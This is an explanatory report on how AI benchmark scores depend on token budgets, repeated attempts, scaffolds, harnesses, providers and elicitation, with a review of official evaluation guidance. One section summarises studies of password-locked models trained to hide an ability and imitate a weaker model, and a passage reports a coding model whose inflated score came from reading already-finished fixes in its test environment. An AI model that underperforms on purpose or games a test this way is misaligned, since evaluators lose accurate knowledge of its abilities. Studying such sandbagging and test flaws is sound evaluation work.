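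*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) suggests a rule for when to stop extending a session and start a new attempt. It compares agents by Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. If one side makes ten times as many independent attempts as the other, it is ten times as likely to have the best one, so making ten times as many attempts is worth exactly 400 points. Extending a session can gain more than that at first, but the returns later decline. Once the gain falls below 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, further tokens are better used for new attempts.

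### Larger budgets in cyber tasks

A model that would eventually solve a task can fail because it reaches a limit on tokens, time or money first. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, AISI reports letting models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private cybersecurity tasks. The company Irregular ran similar tests on its own tasks with up to 1,000 turns. Together, AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

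About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the limit, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. At the highest limit, an average attempt cost about $10 and none cost more than $60. A government can easily afford that, but the total adds up over many tasks and repeats. AISI cautions that its samples were large enough to show the trend but too small to give precise success rates.

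One way to choose a token limit for each attempt is to find the one that uses the fewest tokens per success, counting the tokens spent on failed attempts. When the limit is very low, the number of tokens per success is high because almost every attempt fails. It falls as more attempts succeed, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that would fail anyway. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do has to set a higher limit than the most efficient one.

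The effect was stronger on a long simulated attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The newest models have less room to improve with a larger budget on AISI's shorter cyber tasks. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest of these tasks even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

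Outside cybersecurity, the usual limits lower scores substantially on some tests and barely at all on others. McFadyen and colleagues found that going beyond the typical published budget added about 12 points on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, where testers already allow long attempts. When *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) raised the time limits on Terminal-Bench up to 32-fold, most of the difference between scaffolds disappeared, which suggests that the slower scaffolds had been running out of time rather than being less capable.

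A larger budget can't help much once an agent has made a mistake and doesn't notice. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success rose with the money spent per task on Cybench, a set of offensive security tasks, but didn't meaningfully improve on BOTS v1, a set of defensive tasks. On BOTS v1, the agents often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the key piece of data.

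### Unsolved problems of Paul Erdős

A model's score from one attempt can understate what it achieves with more attempts, because it may solve different problems each time. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a family of tests with very hard mathematics problems. In *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs. Four were the same in both runs, so it solved eight in total. The runs used different software, so chance may not be the only reason the results differed.

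Repeating a test many times can suggest a ceiling, but only for the models tested. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* used 32 runs of GPT-5 and dozens of runs of other models to estimate that even their pooled successes would level off below 70%. Newer models have since far exceeded the old results, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath.

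FrontierMath Erdős, from September 2026, uses 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved that August. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

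Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Over all attempts, including the official run, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The larger budgets probably did more than the retries to raise the count from two to five. Every solution to problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than $300, so none would have counted under the official limit. Astra solved the other two problems within the limit, and it solved those two every time. At $300 per attempt, the results resemble the hypothetical test B, where repeating the run changes nothing.

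This conclusion is tentative, because a model told it has less money might work faster. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Astra disproved Problem 1 during the official run, but Epoch AI had initially metered the spending at another model's lower prices. At Astra's actual prices, the solution cost $405, which was over the limit, so the score is two problems instead of three.

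Astra also failed all 172 attempts at 56 other problems, with two to five attempts at each. Three failures are weak evidence about a single problem, since its pass probability could still be as high as 63%. But by the rule of three, the 172 failures together imply that the average pass probability over those attempts was at most about 1.7%, with 95% confidence.

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, compared with $10,000 in the official run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, so many more were solvable than the five Astra solved. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

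Adamczewski and Bloom warn that announced solutions without a count of failed attempts are "a numerator without a denominator". The official run avoids this problem because the list of problems and the budget were fixed in advance. The additional attempts are useful for finding proofs, since a proof that passes the checker is valid however many attempts it took.

### When pass@k is the right measure

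Pass@k suits tasks where success can be checked reliably and a failed attempt does little harm. Formal proofs can be checked almost perfectly, and programs can be checked reliably if they have thorough tests. A cyberattacker can often see whether a break-in worked, but a failed attempt may alert the victim. For an agent that issues refunds, pass^k is still the better measure.

An imperfect check becomes a bigger problem as the number of attempts grows. If a test suite accepts 1% of wrong programs, a model that never writes a correct program will still appear to solve 63% of the problems if it gets a hundred attempts at each. Testers should inspect some of the successes by hand, especially where only one of many attempts passed.

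Pass@k also rewards guessing. On a four-option test, a model that always answers 60% of the questions correctly and repeats the same wrong answer to each of the others scores 60% however many attempts it gets. A model that guesses at random on every attempt scores about 94% with ten attempts.

McFadyen and colleagues left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which removes most of this problem. If a tester has to keep such questions, the right baseline is the score of a random guesser with the same number of attempts. On a four-option test with ten attempts, that baseline is about 94%, which leaves only six points for a model to show any knowledge. A single attempt or a majority vote would be more informative there.

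## Studies of tuned prompts, tools and extra training

Extra attempts don't help a model that fails for the same reason every time, for example because it always refuses the request or always writes its answer in a form that the scoring program can't read. Elicitation removes such obstacles by changing the instructions, the reasoning effort, the tools or the model itself. The new score is usually closer to the model's best performance, but it can be too high if the tester tunes and tests on the same items.

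### Finding out why the model fails

The tester starts by reading failed answers, because a score doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from one that the model never properly gave. Different failures need different changes:

| Obstacle | What the answers look like | Usual change |
|---|---|---|
| Misread task | A good answer to a different question | Clearer instructions |
| Refusal | The model declines, or leaves out the important part | Different wording, or a version of the model without safeguards |
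| Format error | The right content in a form the scoring program doesn't recognise | Exact format instructions, or a better scoring program |
| Too little room to reason | The answer stops at the limit or skips steps | Higher reasoning effort or a higher token limit |
| Missing tools | A guess at something the model could have calculated or looked up | Tools and a scaffold |
| Unfamiliar kind of task | A reasonable attempt with a poor method | Worked examples or training |

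Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 items right, refuses 10, answers 8 in an unreadable format, runs out of tokens on 6 and gets the other 16 wrong. Eliminating the refusals, format errors and token shortages could raise the score to 84% at most. If the model did as well on those 24 items as on the other 76, it would score about 79%. The real figure would probably be somewhat lower, because items that use up a token limit tend to be hard.

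Refining the instructions takes less effort than the other steps. The tester rewrites an ambiguous sentence, specifies the answer format, reruns a few items and reads the new answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says testers can do this by hand or have a language model propose the changes. It asks them to record every version, including discarded ones, with the reason for each change and its effect on the results.

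According to the Network's guidance, higher reasoning effort generally improves performance but costs more, and the gain varies by subject and can be especially large in advanced mathematics. A tester can try several levels on a small set of items to see where the score stops rising.

Tools and a scaffold change what the model can do between reading the task and answering. With a tool for running code, a model can write a program, read the error message and correct the program before submitting it. The scaffold also determines how much of the history stays in the prompt.

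The last step, fine-tuning, changes the model itself. A developer shows the model examples of the task done well and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make such answers more likely. This can bring out an existing ability or teach a new one, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model had the ability before. It probably did if a few dozen examples raise performance on a wide range of tasks, but probably didn't if thousands of examples help only with near copies of themselves.

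### A 29-point gap on SWE-bench Verified

The size of the gap between a basic set-up and a well-developed one was already clear in early 2025. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), some of them from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested 17 models to forecast how well agents would do on several benchmarks. They used a deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. Each attempt could use up to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. When the history grew too long, the scaffold deleted the oldest messages but kept the instructions.

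Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold, and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the same model. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the leading scaffolds typically gave models more tools or computation, and often included knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again.

Chance can't explain a gap of 29 points on 500 tasks. The 62.2% is somewhat too high because it is the best of many public entries, but even the luckiest of 100 equally good scaffolds would gain only about 5 points by chance. It is less clear how much of the gap would carry over to other programming work, because prompts built around one benchmark may not suit other kinds of tasks. The comparison also changed tools, prompts and computation together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered most.

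Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now obsolete, but the scaffold still matters with newer, better models. Devstral-2, for example, scored very differently with two scaffolds.

The gap between a simple set-up and a tuned one also depends on how much effort developers have put into the benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 agents would reach 54% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 87% with a lot. For the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, they forecast 55% and 66%, a gap of only 11 points. They thought this was probably because developers had put far less effort into Cybench. A small gap can therefore mean either that the simple set-up was adequate or that developers have not yet tried hard to find a better one.

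### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. The model receives no rules and has to work out the controls and the goal by playing. Its score on a level is the ratio of the human baseline number of actions to its own number, squared. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and a model that never finishes the level scores zero.

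ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports results with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the provider built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the earlier part of long conversations, which is called compaction.

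| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The effect of reasoning effort depended on the harness. The best and worst effort levels were 45 points apart with the Standard harness but 3 points apart with the adapter. A tester who measured the value of extra reasoning with only one harness would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other. The run at maximum effort was the cheapest with both harnesses.

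With the Standard harness, the score for no reasoning effort was twice the score for low effort. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, so this difference could be due to chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the difference between the harnesses, which was at least 35 points at all six effort levels.

Because of the squaring, a model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, but that isn't what happened here. ARC Prize compared speed and token use on the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses. These were 167 of the 480 combinations, which covered 80 public and semi-private games at six effort levels. In the other combinations, about two thirds of the total, Astra failed with at least one harness, and the scores suggest it was nearly always the Standard one.

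#### The case for each figure

*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), by two OpenAI staff, argued for the adapter's settings before Astra came out. It examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly. The official harness at that time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with this harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

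OpenAI argues that a test should use these settings because its models train with them and ChatGPT uses them. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a consistent way to compare providers and believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It considers the two harnesses useful for answering different questions and now publishes both results with labels.

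TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues more forcefully that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. It notes that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. It also criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like figure for Astra is 62.7%.

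The criticism of that comparison is correct, but the distinction between system and model is less convincing. No model can play the games without software that determines what it remembers, and the Standard harness is also such software. TNW acknowledges that the adapter uses documented features available to any developer. Unlike a scaffold with instructions for one benchmark, these features contain no hints about the games and only let the model use its own earlier work.

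The 99.9% figure is therefore the better measure of what Astra can do in these games, and 62.7% is a large underestimate. Comparing providers is harder, because a shared harness most handicaps models that depend on features it lacks, while separate harnesses give each provider a different kind of help. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, called this "a potential parity issue" in remarks reported by The Decoder after OpenAI's July experiment. He found it acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

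Neither harness gives the model extra tools. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of model and tools, because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

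### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

Astra's higher score was close to the maximum, so further elicitation could have raised it only slightly. On most tests the best known score is well below the maximum, and nobody can tell how much ability the testers have missed. Researchers have addressed this by hiding a known ability in a model and checking whether the usual methods recover it.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform a task well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The score with the password shows the models' true level, which the researchers then tried to reach without the password.

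Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the whole ability. Training on one task also unlocked other tasks, even some with a different password. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could check answers, reinforcement learning often worked too. It was less dependable, as expected, since a model that never produces a good answer gets no reward to learn from. This lower dependability is a problem for testing very capable models, because people may be unable to write good demonstrations of tasks the model does better than they do.

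In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared more methods. They tested ordinary password-locked models and, to make the ability harder to recover, others trained with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the true level of both types, but activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the internal activity while the model writes, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models.

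A tester who had tried only prompts on the programming task would therefore have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't program well. The difference may be due to the length of the answer. A multiple-choice question needs one correct letter, while a program needs a long series of correct tokens, so a prompt that only partly restores the ability may still be enough for the letter. Hofstätter and colleagues also found that combining methods helped, and they recommend fine-tuning where possible. Outside testers often can't fine-tune a model because they reach it only through its provider's interface.

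Both studies used models much smaller than today's leading ones, and in both the researchers had hidden the ability with a short period of extra training. An ability hidden this way may be easier or harder to recover than one an ordinary model fails to show for other reasons. The experiments are most useful for exposing weak methods. If a method can't recover an ability known to be present, its failure to find one in an ordinary model is little evidence that the ability is absent.

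### When the best prompt is only the luckiest

Elicitation can also produce a score that is too high. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 items, and the model's true score is 60% with every prompt. Each result has a standard error of 6.9 points. If the results are independent, the highest will be on average 1.87 standard errors above the true score, or about 73%. The extra 13 points are due to chance, so the same prompt should score about 60% on new items.

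The expected score of the best prompt depends on the number of prompts and the number of items:

| Prompts tried | 50 items | 200 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 64% | 62% |
| 20 | 73% | 66% | 63% |
| 100 | 77% | 69% | 64% |

These figures assume that results for different prompts are independent. In practice, some items are easy with every prompt, which makes the results differ less. If the pass probability were 0.9 on half the items and 0.3 on the rest, as in the worked example on standard errors, the best of 20 prompts on 50 items would score about 70%.

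Prompts differ in quality, but a small test is bad at finding the good ones. Suppose the prompts' true scores have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, roughly the figure from the earlier discussion of wording. On 50 items, the top-scoring of 20 prompts will appear to be about 14 points better than average, but its true advantage will be only about 1.5 points. On 500 items, it will appear 6 points better and really be about 3 points better. A larger set of tuning items therefore brings the apparent gain closer to the true gain and leads to a better prompt.

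The same selection happens when a developer reruns a test under different conditions and publishes the highest result. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, Stanford researchers cited by TNW, call this "benchmaxxing". Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 include a mild example. A draft of the launch announcement gave 98.6%, which matches the adapter's score at maximum effort, but OpenAI's published post gives 99.9%, the score at high effort. The average over the six effort levels was 98.3%, so choosing the best added less than 2 points, far too little to explain the gap between the two harnesses.

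Tuning can also fit particular tasks for reasons other than luck. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its public games, then tried the harnesses on the whole public set. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The average score on games that suited the harness would have been a very poor predictor of scores on the others.

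### Separate items for tuning and for testing

The remedy is to keep the items that produce the final score away from the tuning. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (July 2026) calls the failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends three sets with no items in common, and refers to the elicitation protocol of the UK's AI Security Institute for more detail:

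- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, which the tester uses to read answers closely and try out ideas by hand.
- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for comparing prompts, settings and tools.
- An evaluation set, typically 20–30% of the items, which the tester doesn't look at until the tuning is over.

In the example with 20 equally good prompts, the winner might score 73% on the tuning set, but its expected score on the evaluation set is 60%, because those items played no part in choosing it. This holds only if the tester leaves the prompt alone afterwards. If the tester tries one more prompt on the evaluation set and keeps the better result, the expected score on 50 items is about 4 points too high.

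The tester should keep items that share a source in the same set. If ten maths problems come from the same template and seven of them are in the tuning set, a prompt tuned to that template will also do well on the other three, and the tester would miss the overfitting. For SWE-bench Verified, this means putting all the items from a given software repository in the same set.

Splitting the items also makes the score less precise. With 200 items, the tester might use 4 for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for evaluation. A score of 60% on 50 items has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. For the model in the worked example, five attempts at each evaluation item would reduce the margin to about 10 points. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the number of items in the exploratory and tuning sets usually matters more than their share of the total. Someone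 with 10,000 items could tune on 1,000 and use most of the rest for evaluation.

With few items, cross-validation is another option. The tester divides the items into four parts, tunes on three and evaluates on the fourth, then repeats this until each part has been used once for evaluation. With 200 items, this would roughly halve the margin of error compared with evaluating on a single part of 50. The four rounds may produce different prompts, so the average pass rate measures the tuning procedure rather than any one prompt. The tester also has to start the tuning from scratch each round, which is easy for a program that searches through prompts but hard for a person who remembers the items.

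A comparison between two models is fair only if both get the same number of trials and the same kind of help, though they need not end up with the same prompt. If a developer tries 20 prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's, its own model has the better-chosen prompt. Testing both models on items that weren't used to choose the prompts removes the luck from the selection, but not this advantage.

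To estimate what a determined attacker could do, a tester should put about as much effort into tuning as the attacker would, including fine-tuning if the model's weights are public. The resulting score would overstate how well the model performs for people who type plain questions into a chatbot, even if the evaluation set was uncontaminated.

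## How published scores are produced, and what official guidance asks

Organisations that publish scores on the same benchmark often run different tests, because each chooses its own prompts, temperature, tools and number of attempts. Most readers see only the final percentage. Official guidance asks evaluators to record these choices and to repeat their tests, but it does not specify how many times.

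### Four ways to run one simple test

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares how four popular software libraries present GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions with four options each, to a model. Even though the questions and options are fixed, the libraries differ in the instructions they add, the system message (a standing instruction that comes before the question) and the default temperature.

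| Library | Added instructions | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | Think step by step | None | 0.0 |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Think step by step, then give the letter in a set format | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Give the final answer as a letter | None | 1.0 |
| openbench (Groq) | Give the letter in a set format | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

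Two of the four libraries come from the same company but use different prompts and temperatures. None of the four uses a strictly plain prompt, because each adds at least a short instruction about how to answer.

Epoch AI then tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, with high reasoning effort, and average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences weren't statistically significant on so few questions, and Epoch AI saw variation in the same range when it used a single implementation throughout.

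The second observation is more useful because it measures the noise directly, and the noise is about as large as theory predicts. If half the variance in the model's results is within items, one run has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the best and worst of eight identical runs would differ by about 6 points on average. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported the range of 74% to 80% as a difference between configurations, without mentioning that it wasn't significant.

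Epoch AI concludes that the prompt typically has a small effect on modern reasoning models in simple tests. The data are consistent with that, but they are so noisy that an effect of two or three points could easily go unnoticed.

According to Epoch AI, evaluators usually run benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond between 8 and 32 times and average the results. Under the same assumption about the variance, the standard error for these 198 questions falls to about 0.7 points with 8 runs and about 0.4 with 32. For its own published results on this test, Epoch AI uses each model's default temperature, no system message, and a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning without worked examples.

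Epoch AI also compares developers' self-reported GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs, and says they match. This is reassuring, but GPQA Diamond has few settings that a developer could adjust, far fewer than tests of agents have.

### Scaffolds and faulty environments

Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Chance can't explain differences this large, since repeated runs of the same agent on this benchmark had standard deviations of less than 2 points in the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues.

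Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, usually good enough for comparing models, but says testers need leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. Customising a scaffold for each model makes direct comparison difficult, and the scaffold's developer may end up fitting it to the test.

An agent's test environment can also distort its score. IQuest-Coder, a coding model with 40 billion parameters, beat much larger models on SWE-bench. The Decoder reports that a developer known as Xeophon then found that the test environment contained the complete history of each software project, including later changes. The model had looked up the finished fixes instead of writing its own. Reading the agent's logs revealed that the score was inflated, which repeating the test would not have done.

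Sometimes the test environment prevents testers from running all the tasks. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of problems with its infrastructure.

### The same model from different providers

Because anyone can host an open model, many companies sell access to the same one. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, kept everything else the same, and averaged four runs. Every model's score differed between providers. The widest gap The Decoder describes was for GLM-4.6, which scored around 80% with the best of 15 providers and below 40% with the worst.

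Much of this spread comes from failures in the providers' services. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. If half the requests still fail after the retries and the model gets 80% of the others right, its score is 40%. Epoch AI chose this rule to show how much providers matter, and doesn't use it for the results on its own benchmarking site.

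The faults took several forms:

- Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived in a short time.
- Some returned empty answers, or answers that broke off before the token limit.
- Some had a lower token limit than they advertised. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens per answer on this test, and some providers don't allow that many.
- Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the correct reasoning effort for gpt-oss from the intermediary OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

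A tester who saw only the Bedrock results might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help the model. Discarding failed requests can also distort the score. Long answers are more likely to hit a token limit and are more common on hard questions, so leaving out those that hit the limit would make the score too high.

Epoch AI found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Scores are therefore least reliable just after a model's release, when people most want them.

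Even with a reliable provider, the choice of programming interface can affect the score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its own Responses interface instead of Chat Completions, a standard that most providers support. MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points on τ-bench between its own interface and Chat Completions. Both companies have an interest in promoting their own interfaces, but others can easily repeat the tests.

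### What developers report

*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's post on the faults of SWE-bench Verified, follows the methods of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from release to release, up to about spring 2026. The table shows what the essay reports about their scores on SWE-bench Verified, with a dash where it doesn't specify a detail.

| Models | Tasks used | Attempts averaged | Tools and reasoning |
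|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | – | Command line, file editor, planning tool |
| Claude 4 | 500 | – | No planning tool, reasoning off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | 5 | Apparently the same as Claude 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 25 | Reasoning on |
| Claude Mythos and Opus 4.7 | – | 5 | Maximum reasoning effort |
| OpenAI models from o3-mini on | 477 | 4 | – |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | 10 | Command line, file tool, submit tool |

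Wherever the essay gives the number of attempts, it is more than one. These headline figures are therefore averages, which estimate pass@1 more precisely than a single run does.

Changing the number of attempts does little to make scores less comparable, although the essay treats it as one reason they aren't comparable. An average over 4 runs estimates the same quantity as an average over 25. If the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, the standard error is about 0.75 points for 4 runs and 0.3 points for 25. The same applies to GPQA, where Anthropic switched between 5 and 10 attempts.

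Changing the tasks, tools or reasoning is a bigger problem because it changes what the score measures. Suppose an OpenAI model is tested on 477 of a benchmark's 500 tasks and solves 80% of them. Its score on all 500 would be between 76.3%, if it failed the other 23, and 80.9%, if it solved them all. A competitor that scored 78% on the full set could be better or worse, and error bars on the two scores would not account for the missing tasks.

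Reasoning settings cause a similar problem within a single company's results. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report it published on the new model, compares several models on SWE-bench Verified. According to the essay, only the scores for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are comparable with each other. Anthropic had turned reasoning off for Opus 4.5 and on for Opus 4.6, so the difference between their scores reflects both the improvement in the model and the effect of the setting.

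OpenAI changed its measure on the AIME mathematics competition from a majority vote over 64 answers to each problem for o1 to a vote over 8 for o3. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. With ties broken at random, a vote over 64 answers is right 95% of the time, but a vote over 8 only 71%. The number of answers in a vote therefore affects the expected score, unlike the number of attempts in an average.

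By GPT-5, OpenAI had apparently dropped the vote and added tools. It warned readers in a footnote not to directly compare results with and without tools. According to the essay, OpenAI reports many of its results without giving the number of attempts or describing the method.

The essay partly excuses these changes by describing the chaos before a launch. A team might plan ten runs, find that three are invalid, and report an average over five because everyone else is ready to release the model. Dropping runs introduces no bias if the team chooses them without looking at the scores. If it kept the best five of ten, and the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, the average would be about 1.1 points too high, which is enough to put a model ahead of a close rival.

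The essay proposes that independent organisations run all the tests that developers report at launch. A developer would give them access to the model at least a week before release. If the developer wanted to use its own scaffold, the testers would publish that result alongside one from a standard set-up. The proposal is based on Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for cars since 1997 and marks ratings from different eras as not comparable.

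The essay acknowledges that developers have little incentive to join, because the current ambiguity benefits them all. It suggests that governments and large companies could require independent tests before signing contracts. Independent testing would remove differences like the one between 477 and 500 tasks. It wouldn't settle which standard scaffold is fair to every model, but publishing both results would show how much the score depends on the scaffold.

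Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks. According to The Decoder, nearly all the benchmarks had flaws in their definitions, choice of tasks or statistical analysis. Because that total includes papers with careful statistics but a vague definition of what they measured, it doesn't show how many papers left out error bars or significance tests.

### What NIST and the International Network recommend

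The main American guidance on running benchmarks is still a draft. NIST released AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The draft covers how to choose benchmarks that fit an objective, run them, and analyse and report the results.

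As of late November 2026, NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version of the draft. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the NIST centre that wrote it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 24 November, the centre requested comments on a different draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which concerns studies of how much a system helps people carry out a task, known as uplift studies.

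For the number of attempts per item, AI 800-2 leaves evaluators to find their own balance between cost and uncertainty.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft. Its members are nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, and the European Union. The guidance is the Network's first best-practice document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and it is mainly for independent evaluators. On repeated attempts and reporting, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that they:

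- make several attempts at each item, to reduce uncertainty and to measure how much the model's answers vary
- balance the number of attempts against the budget, and record the number they choose
- report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian equivalent)
- state both the metric and the way they combined the attempts at each item
- keep full logs and record the model version, provider, prompts, settings and exact version of the test code.

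The guidance doesn't set a minimum number of attempts, so making two attempts per item follows it as much as making fifty. It also leaves open which practices an evaluator with little money should prioritise, and whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice. These questions matter most to the small independent organisations the Network wrote the document for.

For comparability, the Network says evaluators should always score every model's answers in the same way. Whether every model should also get the same prompt and settings depends on the test's purpose, since a test of what each model can do at its best may need different prompts. By this standard, two developers could reasonably use different scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified if both disclosed them.

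The document's glossary describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that evaluators write down, review and approve their experiments, along with a draft of the report, before they start work with the model. This would prevent a developer from choosing the number of runs, or which runs to count, after seeing the scores. It would also show whether the developer had planned to report any other scores.

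The Network also advises evaluators to check that early results roughly match the developer's scores and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a good way to find a faulty provider. But an evaluator who looks for mistakes only when the results disagree will tend to correct errors in one direction and end up with a score too close to the developer's. Checking a sample of logs even when the scores agree would reduce this bias.

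The guidance mainly covers automated question-and-answer tests. The Network says many of its recommendations also apply to agents, but it leaves scaffold design and agent reliability to other documents, even though some of the largest differences between published scores come from scaffolds.

### What the European code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a chapter on safety and security. According to the Network, Appendix 3 of that chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate three qualities:

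- Internal validity means that the result reflects what the evaluator set out to measure, not a fault in the test.
- External validity means that the result also holds outside the test conditions.
- Reproducibility means that someone else can repeat the evaluation and get a consistent result.

A score of 40% that is due to failed requests lacks internal validity, however many times the tester repeats it. A low score also lacks internal validity if the set-up keeps the model from using an ability it has, so poor elicitation can breach the requirement too. Reproducibility can reasonably be read to mean that a second evaluator's average should agree with the first within their margins of error. It can't require exactly the same percentage when identical runs differ by several points. Both evaluators need an estimate of the variation between runs to check whether their averages agree.

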